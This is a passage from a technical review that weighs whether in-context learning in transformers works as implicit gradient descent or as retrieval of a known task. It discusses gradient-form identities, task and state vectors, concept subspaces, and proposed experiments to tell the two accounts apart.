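Dherin and colleagues go on to describe learning dynamics. They add the tokens of the context one at a time, which gives a sequence of matrices $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$, and show that each change has the form of a gradient step,

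$$W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla_W L_i(W_i), \qquad L_i(W) = \operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^{\top} W),$$

where $h$ is a step size and $\Delta_i$ measures how much the next token changes the output of attention. But any sequence has this form. If a single weight goes from 0 to 5 and then to 3, the changes are gradient steps of size 1 on the losses $-5w$ and $2w$. Neither loss has a minimum, and neither measures how well anything fits. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), use the same construction, with what they call a pseudo-loss whose gradient is the update they have already derived.

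Dherin and colleagues themselves state this objection most clearly, in a remark that the gradient form is an algebraic consequence of adding up changes. *In-Context Learning Demystified?* (2025), a sympathetic blog post by Innocenti about their first version, notes that the theory did not cover several layers or more than one generated token. The later extensions address the first limitation.

Dherin and colleagues argue that the changes reflect learning because they shrink to zero when a new token adds nothing, as a learner's updates should when it has nothing left to learn. In a regression transformer, the changes faded as the context grew, but they stayed unstable in a version with a recurrent network in place of attention. However, attention computes a weighted average, and averages become more stable as they include more items. Adding one more number to an average of 100 similar numbers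 changes it very little, with no error signal involved.

Dherin and colleagues also show that linear attention with suitable weights turns the changes into exact gradients of the squared error. The starting rule $\omega_0$ need not be zero, so the residuals $\omega_0 x_i - y_i$ are real errors of an existing rule. But every residual is computed with $\omega_0$ rather than a corrected rule, so the result is one gradient step on all the examples together. They chose these weights by hand and present the result as an existence proof.

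Their most direct evidence is a comparison with fine-tuning. They took a transformer trained on regression, computed the implicit updates for a growing set of examples, and separately fine-tuned its MLP weights on the same examples. The error fell similarly in both cases, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. However, other experiments had already found that small models trained on regression can behave much like gradient descent. A comparison with an untrained network would help, since the identity holds there too and Deutch and colleagues found that untrained networks can score well on this kind of similarity.

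### A single update for all queries

The internal parameter in the first test should define one rule for all queries, so an update that changes with every query isn't a good candidate. Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for a single matrix that best approximates the separate updates for up to 100 queries. For a one-layer regression model, this "thought patch" also worked on new queries, and it became more accurate as they used more queries to compute it. The context acted like one fixed rule here, but the researchers found the matrix with a least-squares fit outside the model.

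It is much less clear whether this works in language models. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) tested a fixed rank-one update of this kind in Qwen2.5-0.5B on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and adding 7. Without demonstrations, the update averaged 13% accuracy, compared with 89% for 16 demonstrations and 56% for a constant task vector written into the weights. It reached 59% on capitals but zero on translation and arithmetic. Skianis and Likas tuned only the update's layer and strength, so a better version may exist. The result suggests that a constant vector summarizes these tasks better than one rank-one change to the weights, but it doesn't contradict the identity, which gives every query its own update.

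### Task vectors as trained parameters

In *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) start from Dai and colleagues' analogy, which assumes an error signal without finding one. They reason that if the vector is like parameters being trained, methods that improve trained parameters might also improve the vector.

Their "state vector" consists of the attention outputs at an arrow in the first several layers, placed end to end. Inserting it in its basic form is mathematically equivalent to patching a task vector. A prompt with ten demonstrations has an arrow in each demonstration and one after the dummy query, and Li and colleagues average the state vectors from the last seven. This resembles a method that averages the weights of several fine-tuned models. They then treat the difference between neighbouring vectors,

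$$E_i = V_i - V_{i-1},$$

as the gradient from one example. They combine these differences with momentum, which carries half of the earlier movement forward, and add the result to the average. The table shows accuracy on six tasks.

| Model | Task vector | Averaged | Averaged, with momentum | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 63.9% | 65.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-J | 35.6% | 41.5% | 43.9% | 55.8% |

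Most of the improvement comes from averaging, which would help with any noisy measurement. In Llama 2 7B, on the task of naming a landmark's country, averaging raised accuracy from 57.8% to 81.0% and cut the standard deviation across runs from 26.3 percentage points to 1.7.

Momentum can also improve a task vector when the model isn't doing gradient descent. Suppose three successive vectors carry 50%, 70% and 80% of the full task signal. Their average carries about 67%. The differences between them are 20 and 10 points, and adding half of the first difference to the second gives a momentum term of $10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20$ points. Adding this term to the average gives 87%, more than any of the three vectors. The calculation only continues a trend, which can arise when a model identifies a familiar task with increasing certainty.

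If the differences $E_i$ behaved like ordinary gradients, one might expect other optimizers to work too. Li and colleagues tried Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam, and zero-shot accuracy dropped to 11.7%, 0.8% and 6.7% respectively, compared with 52.9% for the unimproved task vector. They acknowledge a discrepancy between state vectors and parameters trained by gradient descent. But they didn't search all the settings, and these optimizers rescale every coordinate separately, which could easily ruin a vector whose direction matters, so the failures are only weak evidence against the analogy. The method's successes don't support the analogy much either, because it improves the vector without measuring the model's error on any demonstration.

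### Retrieving a family of tasks and fitting within it

A model could also use training to narrow down the possible tasks and the prompt to fit what remains. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, describe this for linear regression. The rule is $y = w \cdot x$, but $w$ can vary only within a small subspace,

$$w = U\beta,$$

where $U$ is the same for all tasks in the family and $\beta$ holds the few numbers that differ between prompts. Suppose that the inputs have 100 coordinates and $\beta$ has two. A learner that knows $U$ can determine the rule from two suitable examples without noise, while one that doesn't needs 100. In this picture the model retrieves $U$ from training and fits $\beta$ to the prompt. The small transformer of Han and colleagues, which recognised the four relevant inputs and then worked out their weights, is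 a case of this.

Tang and colleagues prove that the error in ridge regression splits into two parts. One comes from estimating $\beta$ and depends mainly on how many coordinates $\beta$ has, and the other comes from irrelevant directions. They also point out that the ridge estimate of $\beta$ can equal the Bayesian posterior mean given the examples. Fitting by least error and weighing known possibilities can therefore give exactly the same prediction.

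They then looked for such a subspace in Llama 3 8B, using 34 factual relations such as country to capital. They paired each prompt of 12 demonstrations with a corrupted version that broke the relation. At layer 30, they selected 73 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions based on how strongly each varied with the target outputs, and patched only those from the intact prompt into the corrupted one.

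| Patch | Accuracy | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (corrupted prompt) | 40.0% | – |
| Whole hidden state | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| 73 selected dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| Intact prompt | 66.0% | – |

In another test, they replaced this part of the state with the corresponding part from a prompt for a different relation. The model's answer followed the new relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task.

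These controls show that the selected directions matter, but not that they encode a task. The patched states came from prompts with the same query, so by layer 30 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, the state may already contain the answer, for example "Paris", and not just the relation "capital of". Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dummy query. Selecting dimensions by their link to the outputs also makes them more likely to encode answers. Tang and colleagues caution that their theory doesn't prove how a transformer works internally and that their results don't imply a low-dimensional circuit.

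They also found that the coordinates varied less between prompts with more demonstrations, and that most of the narrowing happened between one and four demonstrations. An estimate of $\beta$ should behave like this, but so should a choice among known relations, since more examples make the right relation more obvious.

### Observations that could separate fitting from retrieval

de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense but that a full description of it requires experiments. Comparing final outputs won't be enough to identify the method. Skianis and Likas had large models such as Claude Opus 5.5 edit the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B without gradient descent, and in most runs they wrote a task vector into the weights. On average, the edited models agreed with in-context learning on 83 to 85% of queries. Models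 fine-tuned by gradient descent on the same examples agreed on 81 to 83%, and both groups repeated its wrong answers about equally often.

Rules with a continuous parameter would be more informative. If the model fits the slope, a vector taken from prompts showing $y = 2.37x$ should make it use a slope of 2.37 in a zero-shot prompt, and a vector from prompts with 2.41 should give 2.41. A model that can only retrieve familiar rules should drift towards values such as 2 or 2.5. The tests on "add $k$" in Llama 3 8B can't distinguish fitting from retrieval, because they used only whole numbers from 1 to 30. A clear success would show that the model fits a parameter, but not that it does so by correcting errors.

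Conflicting examples could also help test for implicit optimization. Suppose half the demonstrations add 2 and half add 6. The least-squares rule is "add 4", so for a query of 10 it gives 14, which neither set of examples supports. A model that weighs the two known rules should split its probability between 12 and 16. Xiong and colleagues found this kind of split on prompts with several tasks, but most of those tasks, such as translating into French or Spanish, have no midpoint. The test isn't perfect, because a model that assumes noisy outputs might also retrieve "add 4".

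To find out whether the model corrects errors, researchers would have to interfere with the fitting while it is under way. In the earlier regression example, the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) support a weight of 2. Suppose researchers find where a model stores its provisional weight and change it from 1.5 to 3. The residuals become −1 and −2, and with the same step size as before, the next layer should reduce the weight to 2.5 and the following layer to 2.25. A model that had only retrieved a rule would not be expected to bring the weight back to 2. Since networks often compensate for damage anyway, the researchers would also need to change the demonstrated outputs. If the examples become (1, 5) and (2, 10), an error-correcting model should move the same weight of 3 up towards 5.
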